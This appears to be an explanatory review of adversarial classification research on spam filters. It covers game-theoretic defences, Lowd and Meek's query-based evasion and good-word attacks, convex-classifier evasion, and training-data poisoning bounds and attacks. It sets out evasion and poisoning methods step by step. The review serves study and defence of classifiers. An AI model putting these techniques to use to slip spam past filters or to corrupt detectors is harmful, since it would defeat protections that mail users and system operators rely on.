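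Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. At the lowest penalty, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 spam messages, compared with 94 for the ordinary filter when nobody attacked it. When the attacker used synonyms, the adversary-aware filter recovered only part of the loss and let through 164 messages, about a third of the spam. The ordinary filter blocked one or two legitimate messages in each test, while the adversary-aware filter blocked only one across all the tests, in the synonym test at the lowest penalty. This fits the reasoning about undisguised spam, but a difference of one or two messages in 2,412 is weak evidence.

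Both the attack and the defence ran quickly, taking less than 5 milliseconds per message on average, except for the added-length attack, which took about half a second. The researchers also trained the filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a second collection of 1,431 emails. The results were only slightly worse than with training on the second collection itself, so the method tolerated some difference between the training and test emails.

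The simulated spammer used exactly the algorithm, costs and gains that the adversary-aware filter assumed, so the experiment did not test a similar difference between the assumed spammer and the real one. The results show how much a defender can gain from a correct model of the attacker. A real defender would probably gain less.

### Why the repeated game oscillates

Real spammers would respond to the new filter, so Dalvi and colleagues extended the game to further rounds. They had no algorithm for computing the best attack on the adversary-aware filter, so they assumed that the spammer keeps treating it as naive Bayes. After each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and finds the cheapest disguises against that model. The filter's owner then uses the same model to work out which disguises to expect. The researchers justified this simplification by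 checking that the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the filter it imitated.

In the added-words game on Ling-Spam, the adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average utility kept alternating between two values because spammers changed which words they added. If "meeting" is typical of legitimate mail, spammers put it in their messages, and the next model learns that it is common in spam. Spammers then switch to other words, "meeting" becomes rare in spam again, and the model after that treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, so spammers go back to using it.

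The game may still have an equilibrium despite this alternation. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Players who always choose the best reply to the last round will repeat the same cycle of choices, yet the game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Dalvi and colleagues left open which adversarial classification games have an equilibrium and when repeated play would reach it.

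### Three questionable assumptions

The first version of the game assumes that both players know everything about each other, including costs, gains and the trained filter. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this is unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess. A year later, Lowd and Meek rejected the assumption that the spammer knows everything about the filter. It is just as doubtful that the filter's owner knows everything about the spammer, since the backward calculation depends on knowing what an extra word costs a spammer and what a delivered message is worth.

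The analysis also assumes that the spammer doesn't know about the defence. This makes the backward calculation possible, because the filter's owner can compute exactly how the spammer would attack ordinary naive Bayes. It also makes the defence fragile. The formula shows that a spammer who learned of the defence could get a "free pills" message past the filter without disguising it.

Finally, the training data must predate any tampering. Without the frequency of each word in undisguised spam, the filter cannot estimate how common the possible original messages are. But by 2004 spammers had been adding innocent words for some time, so a collection of recent spam would already contain many disguised messages.

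Later models dealt with the first two assumptions more than with the third.

### Looking for a stable outcome

A few years later, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, asked where the contest would end if both sides kept adapting. They used a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. The attacker first changes the statistical distribution of the malicious inputs, and the defender then builds the best classifier for the changed data. The spammer now foresees this reply and chooses the change that will bring the most benefit after it. According to a theorem stated without proof in the paper, neither side has a reason to change strategy once they reach this point, even if they play again.

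They used simulated annealing, which tries random modifications and gradually becomes more selective, to search for the attacker's best change. The data were artificial, with six numerical features per input. An undetected input gave the attacker a payoff of 1, minus a penalty for how far the attacker had altered it. When false positives and false negatives were equally bad for the defender, an attacker who altered nothing had an average payoff of 0.19. Altering inputs without penalty raised this to 0.50, but a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change reduced it to 0.20, about the same as altering nothing.

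This suggests that a filter's designer should choose features that are hard to fake, even if they are not the most accurate at first. Kantarcioglu and colleagues contrasted the words in a message, which spammers can easily change, with the network address it comes from. But in their model, each player still knows the other's payoffs in full, and they did not measure what real spammers pay.

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had the attacker and defender each move without seeing the other's choice. This suits a spammer who has to design a campaign without access to the provider's current filter. They also dropped the assumption, which methods that train for the worst case rely on, that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

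Their main result was a set of conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. With several equilibria, the filter's owner might prepare for one while the spammer plays another, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad for both. In 2010 the mathematician Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) described the error and proved a revised theorem in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. Apart from technical conditions on the cost functions, the theorem requires large enough penalties on the two players' extreme moves. In one version of their filter, based on logistic regression, the owner is penalized for large weights and the spammer for large changes to the messages. If all messages count equally, the equilibrium is unique when the product of the two penalty rates is at least 1. In trials that broke this condition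 by a factor of up to four, the search still reached the same equilibrium from every starting point. With larger violations, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

They compared this filter with ordinary logistic regression on four email collections, each time training on 400 messages and averaging the results over 100 repetitions. The scores are F-measures, which combine the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam. A perfect filter scores 1.

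| Email collection | Ordinary filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, attack | Equilibrium filter, no attack | Equilibrium filter, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider, 2007–2010 | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007, a public test set | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The equilibrium filter did better under attack in all four collections, but it lost some accuracy when there was no attack. On the provider's mail, the loss without an attack (0.033) was larger than the gain under attack (0.013), so the filter would be worth using there only if attacks were common. Brückner and colleagues simulated the attack because they could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium strategy.

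Their game still assumes that both players know each other's cost functions, a requirement that proved hard to meet in the experiments. The researchers tried to estimate the spammer's penalty rate from newer messages kept out of training. The rate made almost no difference to the filter's performance on those messages, but it mattered for the later mail in the test set. They concluded that the rate is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or separate knowledge of the spammer.

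Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio returned to the question of stability in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2017). They noted that the 2004 study computes only best replies, so each player adapts just once, and they gave an algorithm for finding every Nash equilibrium of a related game. In their game, the attacker receives an immediate reward for an attack and a fixed penalty if it is detected. The defender gains by detecting attacks and loses by raising false alarms.

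They found that the defender must choose the classification rule at random, as in matching pennies. The defender needs only simple rules that flag any behaviour whose reward to the attacker exceeds some threshold. The attacker should imitate normal users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that reward it most. This explains how a contest that oscillates under fixed rules can be stable when the rules are chosen at random. The problem of knowledge remains, because both players in this game know how often normal users behave in each possible way.

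### Replacing certainty with probabilities

In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues (2019) kept the backward calculation of 2004 but dropped the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's costs and beliefs. They described these with probability distributions instead. From the distributions they drew many simulated attackers, 1,000 for each possible original message in the main experiments, and worked out each one's best attack. If 800 of the 1,000 would turn "free pills" into the four-word message, that original counts in the sum with a weight of 0.8, whereas in the 2004 version each weight is either 0 or 1.

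This also treats undisguised spam more sensibly. Suppose the other 200 imaginary spammers would send "free pills" without disguising it. Such messages would then make up about 1,094 of every 100,000 spam messages and 71 of every 100,000 legitimate ones. The ratio is about 15 to one, so the filter blocks them, whereas the 2004 formula lets them all through.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the idea on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with an attacker who could add one word. They varied the gap between the attacker's estimate of the risk of detection and the estimate the defender had assumed. When the gap was small, the new method and the version with full knowledge did about equally well, unless the defender had allowed for far too much uncertainty. As the gap grew, the full-knowledge version became less accurate, while the new method stayed above 87% in every case. The 2004 experiment did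 not include this comparison, though the attackers in the newer test were still simulated.

When the attacker added two words, ordinary naive Bayes missed all the spam in Ling-Spam, while the new method missed 5.7%. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the new method missed 30.5% of the spam and blocked 13.2% of the legitimate mail, but naive Bayes did worse on both counts.

Uncertainty greatly increases the amount of computation. With n words there can be 2ⁿ possible disguises, and the computer has to simulate attackers for every original that might have led to the received message. To reduce the work, Naveiro and colleagues limited the number of words an attacker could add and examined only a random sample of the originals. Sampling half of them typically doubled the speed and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%.

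The defender also has to guess what the attacker believes about the filter, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Naveiro and colleagues suggest continuing this reasoning as far as the available information allows, and making no particular assumption beyond that. Their method still requires training data that no attacker has tampered with.

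## Measuring what an attacker can learn from test messages

The spammer in the 2004 game could see the weight the filter gave each word. Real spammers usually can't, and in December 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian spam filters, thought this would protect people whose filters learn from their own mail. He argued, in a passage quoted by Virus Bulletin, that the best disguises are words typical of the recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or terms from work. These words differ from one recipient to the next, and he believed that spammers "have no way of figuring out what they are".

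### One filter trained on another's answers

Thirteen months later, at the MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming presented a way to find them. He described two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian filter he had written. In one, he added random words to a short spam message without getting any feedback, and only 0.04% of these messages got through.

In the other attack, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. Each copy contained a web bug, a remote image that a mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. Each request for the image showed that a copy had reached the inbox, and he used the words in that copy to train another Bayesian filter. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) repeats the press's name for this second filter, the "evil" filter. This gave him a small set of words that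 could get a spam message past POPFile.

The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled readers of a Python mailing list. A contributor to the *spam classification breaker* thread guessed that Graham-Cumming might have stayed at a Marriott during a conference in Berkshire. If so, Paul Graham was right that good words are personal. But the attacker did not need to know anything about the recipient to find them.

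Another reader suggested collecting words from web pages and public posts that mention the victim's address, instead of sending the 10,000 messages. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in *spam classification breaker* that he had tried this, and that it worked less well than sending test messages. Still, he found that around 40% of the uncommon words near his own address were typical only of his legitimate mail.

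Graham-Cumming considered the 10,000-message attack impractical. It defeated a single user's filter, and it fails if the mail program does not load remote images. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood was relieved that a Windows XP update had just made Outlook Express block such images by default in mail from strangers.

Lowd and Meek also pointed out that the attacker learns very little from a blocked message, and so depends on finding a random group of words strong enough to get the message through. At the 0.04% success rate of the attack without feedback, 10,000 messages would produce about four successes. They looked for methods that let the attacker learn from blocked messages too, and for a way to determine how many messages such a method needs.

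### What the attacker is looking for

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek defined the problem precisely and called it adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE learning. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker can then send any other message as a query, and sees only whether the filter blocks it.

The attacker also has a base message b, the version of the advertisement that would sell best. Every departure from it has a cost:

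cost(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the disguised message, bᵢ is its value in the base message, and cᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. For example, cᵢ would probably be higher for removing the product's name than for removing most other words. Lowd and Meek call this a linear cost function. They call it uniform if every cᵢ equals 1, and the cost is then the number of words the spammer adds or disguises.

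The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the cost of the cheapest message that gets through:

MAC = min cost(x), for all x that the filter accepts

Finding the exact minimum may take too many queries, so the definition also allows an approximation. An attacker solves the problem within a factor k by finding a message that the filter accepts and whose cost is at most k × MAC. For example, if a disguise needs at least 10 changes, a factor of 2 allows up to 20.

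A family of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable, for a given set of cost functions, if a single algorithm always finds such a message with a polynomial number of queries. This means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting messages. With 1,000 features that are either present or absent, a method that needs n² queries for n features would take a million queries, while a method that tries every combination would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

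An ACRE attacker's task is easier than learning the whole classifier. In the standard theory of the time, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a learner succeeds by correctly predicting the labels of most inputs drawn from some distribution. An ACRE attacker needs only one message that gets through and still serves the attacker's purpose well, and doesn't need to know how the filter treats almost all other messages. The definition of the task assumes no distribution of messages, because the attacker chooses every query.

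The task can still require an exponential number of queries unless the attacker is lucky. Lowd and Meek imagined a filter that blocks everything except two messages, one that the attacker already has and another much closer to the advertisement. Each blocked message rules out only itself, so the attacker learns nothing else about where the closer one is. A filter that blocks only messages with one particular combination of features is much easier to learn. The attacker starts from a blocked message, changes each feature in turn, and sees which changes get it accepted. This reveals the whole rule in n queries, one per feature.

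### Measuring every feature against one

Lowd and Meek concentrated on linear classifiers and began with features that can take any numerical value.

The attack needs two inputs that differ in a single feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. This pair is called a sign witness because it shows whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. To find one, the attacker starts with a blocked input and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted one. The label must flip at some point, because the last version is identical to the accepted input. The inputs just before and after the flip are the sign witness, and finding them takes at most one query per feature.

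Labels can reveal only the ratios between weights, since doubling every weight and the threshold leaves all labels the same. The attacker can therefore set the size of the weight in the witness pair to 1 and measure the others against it:

1. Adjust the witness feature by repeated halving until the input is accepted but lies almost exactly on the threshold.
2. Move the same feature one unit further into the accepted side. The score is now almost exactly 1 below the threshold.
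3. Change one other feature until the filter blocks the input, first in steps that double in size, then by halving the interval. If this takes a change of d units, the size of that feature's weight is about 1/d.
4. Return to the input from step 2 and repeat for each remaining feature.

A feature that has to change by 4 units to flip the label has a weight of 1/4, and one that has to change by half a unit has a weight of 2. If neither a very large increase nor a very large decrease flips the label, the attacker treats the weight as zero.

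The best disguise then changes only one feature of the base message, the one with the highest weight relative to its cost. Suppose the feature with weight 2 costs 5 per unit of change and the feature with weight 1/4 costs 0.5. Each unit of cost lowers the score by 0.4 if spent on the first feature and by 0.5 if spent on the second, so the second is the better choice despite its lower weight. Changing both would cost more for the same reduction in score.

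Small measurement errors may lead the attacker to choose a slightly worse feature, but they have a limited effect on the cost. Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, for any ε above zero. With ε = 0.1, the attacker's cost is at most 10% above the minimum. Greater precision takes few extra queries, because the number per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

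### Words that are either present or absent

The method does not work for the spam filters in the experiments, because each word is either in the message or not. The attacker can't add a word gradually until the label changes, and adding one strong word may not be enough to change it.

Some words may never affect whether a message is blocked. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 11. The first three words can produce totals of 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. Adding 0.5 to any of these never takes the score across 11, so the fourth word never changes a label. If the threshold is 12 instead, the fourth word can change a label. A message with the words worth 3 and 9 scores exactly 12 and gets through, but adding the fourth word raises the score to 12.5, and the filter blocks it.

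With three other words there are eight totals to check, and the number doubles with each additional word. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a word can ever change a label is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, although anyone who has a sign witness can confirm it with two queries. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, just as the example involves deciding whether any of the words' weights add up to the threshold. The calculation itself is hard, even for someone who can read all the weights.

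The attacker can avoid the problem, because a word that never changes a label is useless for a disguise. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with the accepted message and treats it as a very expensive disguise of the advertisement, with every difference between the two counting as one change. It then makes the disguise cheaper in two ways:

- It undoes any single change that the disguise does not need.
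- It replaces any two changes with one new change, if the filter still accepts the result.

Each successful step reduces the number of changes by one, and the algorithm stops when neither kind of step works. If all changes count equally, the resulting disguise has at most twice the fewest possible changes.

To see why, suppose the score has to fall by 12 and the smallest disguise that achieves this uses three words. At least one of them must lower the score by 4 or more. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped with seven words, more than twice as many, and none of them among those three. It has already removed every unnecessary change, so any six of the seven lower the score by less than 12. If those six are split into three pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than 4. Replacing that pair with the word that lowers it by 4 or more would keep the message acceptable with one fewer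 change, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The full proof also covers disguises that share some of their words.

The argument depends on every word having the same cost. If costs differ, replacing two low-cost words with one strong, high-cost word could raise the total cost of the disguise.

### The test on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek experimented on the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. They imagined a spammer who opens an account behind the filter and sends test messages to it. This spammer doesn't know all the features but can guess that ordinary English words are among them. Lowd and Meek gave the spammer one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words.

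They also made the algorithm more efficient. It kept a record of failed changes, since these would not help later either, and tested only enough pairs to guarantee that at least one was average or worse.

The researchers ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, starting each run with one spam and one legitimate message. They then compared the attack's cost with the true minimum.

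| Words available | Filter | Median number of changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
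| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, at least half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The worst needed 50% more, while the theorem allows up to 100% more. Reducing the dictionary to 1,000 words cut the median number of queries by about nine tenths, but added 2 changes to the median disguise for the maximum entropy filter and 8 to 11 for naive Bayes. A spammer who makes a sensible guess at the features can therefore use far fewer queries.

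Even a disguise that uses close to the minimum number of changes may not leave a useful message. Against naive Bayes, the most extensive disguises needed more than 700 changes, which would probably leave little of the advertisement intact.

The table also leaves out the runs that failed at the start because the algorithm never found a sign witness, which were 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. While searching for the pair, the simulated spammer could change anything in the body of the message but not the subject line or the headers, and in these runs the features it could not change probably decided the label. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could adjust the subject line or, at worst, start again with two different messages. They did not report testing this, though it is plausible.

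### Word lists for a whole campaign

The ACRE algorithm disguises one message. A spammer with many different advertisements would rather have a list of words that works for all of them. Lowd and Meek studied such lists in their paper on good word attacks, and measured each list by how many of its words it took to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

The first attacks used no queries. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already doing it. Common English words helped, but it took at least 845 of them. The best guesses came from comparing ordinary English text with a public archive of spam and choosing words that were much more frequent in the ordinary text. With Reuters news articles from 1987 as the ordinary text, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes. For the maximum entropy filter, the best source was a collection of messages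 from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and it took 149 words. A spammer wouldn't know which source to use, and the wrong one could require many more words. Against the maximum entropy filter, for example, it took 735 words from the Reuters list.

With queries, the spammer no longer has to guess. The spammer first finds two messages that differ in one word, one that the filter barely blocks and one that it barely accepts. The spammer then tests each dictionary word by adding it to the blocked message. If the filter now accepts the message, the word is good, and even a fairly weak good word will pass this test. The simpler attack stops when it has found enough good words.

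A longer attack also finds the strongest good words by testing them against spam words. The spammer adds one spam word and one good word to the barely blocked message. If the filter accepts the result, the good word outweighs the spam word. Repeating this with different spam words separates the strong good words from the weak ones.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: queries |
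|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess without queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two and also seemed a little safer against a spammer who could only guess. It was much easier to evade once the spammer could send queries, because the spammer could use them to find its very strong good words, which were hard to guess from news articles or Usenet. A tester who considered only spammers without feedback would therefore have misjudged which filter was safer against a spammer with a test account.

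Lowd and Meek tried to make the maximum entropy filter harder to evade by training another one with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries, but the new filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. They expected that an even stronger penalty might help further, while lowering accuracy when nobody attacks.

### What a query costs

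The number of queries an attack needs is a poor measure of security unless one also knows what the attacker gains from them. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages past a filter. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many to be worthwhile. The Hotmail filters were global, with the same weights for every user, so a spammer could have used the results of the same queries to reach all of them.

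The counts also depend on the algorithm. Lowd and Meek designed theirs to be general and easy to analyse, and said that knowledge of the domain could reduce the number of queries significantly. The median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes therefore applies to one particular method, and a defender can't rely on spammers needing that many. The attacker can also save time by testing many words at once, since most queries don't depend on each other's results. Lowd and Meek described the ACRE algorithms as practical on their conference poster, which seems fair for a large mail provider but much less so for a personal filter.

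### Withholding or blurring the answers

The obvious defence is to give the attacker no feedback. Graham-Cumming argued in a 2006 Virus Bulletin article that this trivially defeats such attacks. Mail programs can refuse to load remote images, and servers can stop reporting which messages they rejected. Withholding feedback works for a filter that one person trains at home, but not for a public mail service, where the spammer can open an account, send messages to it and look in the inbox.

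Another defence is to keep answering test messages but make the answers unreliable. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that inconsistent answers would defeat their algorithms as written, but rejected the defence because an attacker could easily adapt. Suppose the filter gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently for each message. An attacker who sends every test message five times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The defence makes the attack take five times as many queries, but it also makes the filter misclassify 10% of everyone's mail.

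The filter's owner could limit the damage by adding errors only near the threshold, where the attacker does most of the measuring. But then the attacker could tell from inconsistent answers that a message is close to the threshold. Lowd and Meek supported these objections with reasoning, not experiments, and their ACRE paper left open under what conditions an attack can work despite noise.

They also considered looking for the attack itself, since a list of unrelated words at the end of an advertisement is conspicuous. A spammer could avoid detection by searching the web for paragraphs that contain many of the words.

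To test retraining, the only remedy they found effective, they divided their 10,000 test messages into two halves and disguised the spam in one half with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good words. They added words to each spam message until it got through or they had added 100. Then they retrained both filters on the original data plus this half and tested them on the other half.

Before retraining, adding words from the list of strongest good words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, the same attack left naive Bayes blocking 1.4% more spam than it had before any attack, and maximum entropy 0.15% less. Results for the simpler word list were similar, and the filters also performed well on spam without added words. Retraining almost eliminated the difference in vulnerability between the two filters, which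 suggests that a maximum entropy filter depends more on being retrained often.

Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary and stressed that they covered only one plausible scenario. The 5,000 new messages would have had little effect among 500,000 old ones, so the researchers duplicated them before retraining and chose the number of copies that gave the best results on test data. The results may therefore be somewhat better than a filter's owner could expect. More importantly, the simulated spammer kept using the old list of words after the filters had changed. The experiment shows that retraining can make a known list useless, but it did not measure how quickly a spammer could find another one.

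### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates the weight of every feature, which amounts to reconstructing the classifier. This is feasible when the classifier's boundary is flat, but the number of queries needed to reconstruct a curved boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features.

In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an attacker can often skip this step. They studied classifiers whose blocked inputs or accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. With a linear classifier, both sets are convex. If an anomaly detector accepts everything within a certain distance of typical behaviour, its accepted set is a ball, which is convex.

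The problem is easier when the blocked set is convex. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether any disguise with a cost of at most C gets through, where the cost is again the weighted sum of the changes. With two features, the inputs within this limit form a diamond around the original input. The attacker reaches each of its four corners by increasing or decreasing one feature until the cost is C. With D features there are 2D corners, so the attacker needs at most 2D queries to test them all. If the classifier accepts a corner, the attacker has found a disguise that costs C. If it blocks every corner, it also blocks every input between them, because the blocked set is convex, so no disguise within the limit gets through.

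The attacker then raises or lowers C and repeats the test. If the minimum cost is between 1 and 16, the attacker first tries C = 4, the geometric mean, and five rounds are enough to find a disguise within 10% of the minimum. With 1,000 features, this takes at most 10,000 queries. Even then, the attacker doesn't know where most of the boundary lies.

Nelson and colleagues also found a version of this search that needs fewer queries. If L is the number of rounds, the simple search takes a number of queries proportional to L × D, the same as Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers. The improved version runs several rounds on one direction before checking the others, which reduces the total to roughly L + √L × D. It therefore needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method even on the linear classifiers that method was designed for.

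They also proved that, in the worst case, any method against a convex blocked set needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L. With fewer than D queries, the blocked inputs the attacker has found all lie in a flat slice of the space, leaving at least one direction unexplored. Two classifiers could then have given the same answers even if only one of them would let through a lightly disguised message in that direction. This limit is more useful to a defender than the number of queries a particular attack needs, because it applies to every algorithm. But it is modest, and it describes the attacker's worst case, so a particular classifier may be easier to evade.

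If the accepted set is convex, testing the diamond's corners isn't enough, because the set may touch the diamond in the middle of a side. Nelson and colleagues adapted a method that takes random walks through the accepted set and repeatedly cuts away the part where no disguise within the budget can be. Testing a single budget takes on the order of D⁵ queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, so it counts as efficient in the theory, but for a detector with 54 features, like the one for the Abilene network, D⁵ is about 459 million. Whether the number of queries is polynomial or exponential determines if an attack scales, but not if it is practical.

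The number of queries an attacker needs can also depend on the cost function. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the work, examined costs based on straight-line distance instead of the sum of the changes. The inputs within a given distance then form a round ball without corners, and enclosing it closely can take an exponential number of test points. When the set of blocked inputs is convex, finding a near-optimal disguise can therefore require exponentially many queries. A claim that a classifier resists queries has to state the cost function, because the same classifier can be easy to evade when cost is the sum of the changes but hard to evade when it is straight-line distance.

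All these results assume the attacker knows the features and can test any combination of values. A spammer has to send an actual email, and it may be difficult to write one with exactly the feature values the algorithm requires. The queries also spread out from the message the spammer wants to send, which makes them easier for a defender to recognise. Nelson and colleagues noted that real attackers would need to be covert, but ignored this because they wanted to analyse the best possible attack.

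Finally, the classifier must stay the same while the attacker searches. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge needed to defeat a filter today would be useful tomorrow. Five years later, Nelson and colleagues still listed attacks on a classifier that learns from the queries as an open problem. Such a classifier would keep changing, which could make the search harder, but the attacker's test messages would also become part of its training data.

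## Measuring the damage from corrupted training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants data in the incoming messages that a filter trains on, so that the filter learns the wrong thing. Testing for this vulnerability means measuring how much error a given amount of planted data can cause.

### A limit for every learner

The oldest measure of this damage comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their version of PAC learning, a learner requests labelled examples and must find, with high probability, a rule whose error is below a small number ε, whatever distribution the examples come from. They applied this limit to each class separately, so with ε = 0.05 a spam filter must misclassify less than 5% of spam and less than 5% of legitimate mail.

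In Kearns and Li's model of malicious error, each request for an example has a fixed probability β of returning one chosen by an adversary, who can invent the input, mislabel it or both. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li had careless teachers and failing equipment in mind more than attackers. They assumed the worst case because nobody can predict how a hardware fault will corrupt the data.

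They proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if

β < ε / (1 + ε)

For ε = 0.05, the corrupted share has to stay below about 4.8%, even with more examples or computing time. The theorem requires only that the possible rules include two that agree on some inputs and disagree in both directions on others.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose that invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate in the first, and the reverse is true in the second. In the first situation, 2,000 genuine spam messages consist of 1,900 pill advertisements and 100 invoices, and the attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled as spam. In the second, the genuine spam consists of 1,900 pill advertisements and 100 newsletters, and the attacker adds 100 invoices labelled as spam. In both, the examples labelled as spam are 1,900 pill advertisements, 100 invoices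 and 100 newsletters. The attacker corrupts the legitimate examples in the same way, with invoices and newsletters swapped. The learner therefore has no basis for choosing between the two situations, and the wrong choice produces an error of 5% on each class. The attacker needs to supply 100 of every 2,100 examples, or 4.8%, to cause this error.

Random mistakes do much less harm. If users accidentally mislabel 20% of all messages, 80% of the invoices are still labeled correctly, and with enough examples the learner can tell which label is correct. Kearns and Li contrasted their limit with a result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who had shown that for some kinds of rules an efficient learner can tolerate any rate of random label errors below 50%.

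The limit is far stricter for a learner that sees examples of only one class, such as an anomaly detector trained only on normal activity. Suppose the correct rule is a combination of some of n yes-or-no features, such as "has A and B but not C". A learner that must succeed almost every time can tolerate a corrupted share of less than ε/(n − 1). With ε = 0.05 and 101 features, the corrupted share must be below one example in 2,000.

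Solving the first inequality for ε gives the lowest error that any learner could guarantee, β/(1 − β), which is about 1% if the attacker controls 1% of the data. Kearns and Li also proved that a rule that disagrees with the fewest possible training examples has an error below ε if β is less than ε/4 and the sample is large enough. With 1% of the data corrupted, the best achievable guarantee is therefore between about 1% and 4%, although finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computing. These figures assume that some rule available to the learner is perfectly correct. Real spam filters don't meet that assumption, so the figures are only a rough standard for judging them.

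*Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) showed how many more examples a learner needs as the corrupted share approaches the limit. If the share is Δ below the limit, the number grows at least as fast as ε/Δ² + d/Δ, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d measures how flexible the available rules are. Halving Δ quadruples the first term. In the malicious-error model, chance determines which examples the adversary can replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares this model with one in which the adversary inspects the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace.

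### Dragging a detector towards an intrusion

The theorem does not show how to attack any particular system. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues worked out the best attack on an anomaly detector they had kept simple so that they could analyse it exactly.

The detector represents each event as a point in space. It accepts points inside a sphere of fixed radius centred on the mean of its training data, and treats points outside as anomalies. To keep up with changes, it regularly retrains on all the points it has accepted. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that lies outside the sphere.

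Submitting the intrusion itself achieves nothing, because the detector rejects it and does not train on it. The detector accepts points on the edge of the sphere, so the attacker places points where the edge crosses the line from the centre to the intrusion. Retraining moves the centre towards these points, and the attacker can then place more points on the new edge, a little closer to the intrusion.

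Let Mᵢ be the total number of points after round i. The new points in that round all lie one radius from the old centre, so the mean moves by a fraction of a radius equal to their share of the total:

shift in round i = (Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁) / Mᵢ = 1 − Mᵢ₋₁ / Mᵢ

In the first round there are no older points, so the centre moves a full radius. Over T rounds, the total shift in radii is:

D = T − Σ Mᵢ₋₁ / Mᵢ, for i = 2 to T

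The attacker does best by multiplying the total by the same factor in every round, which makes each round after the first equally effective. This gives a lower bound on the number of points M that the attacker needs in order to move the centre by D radii:

M ≥ ((T − 1) / (T − D))^(T − 1)

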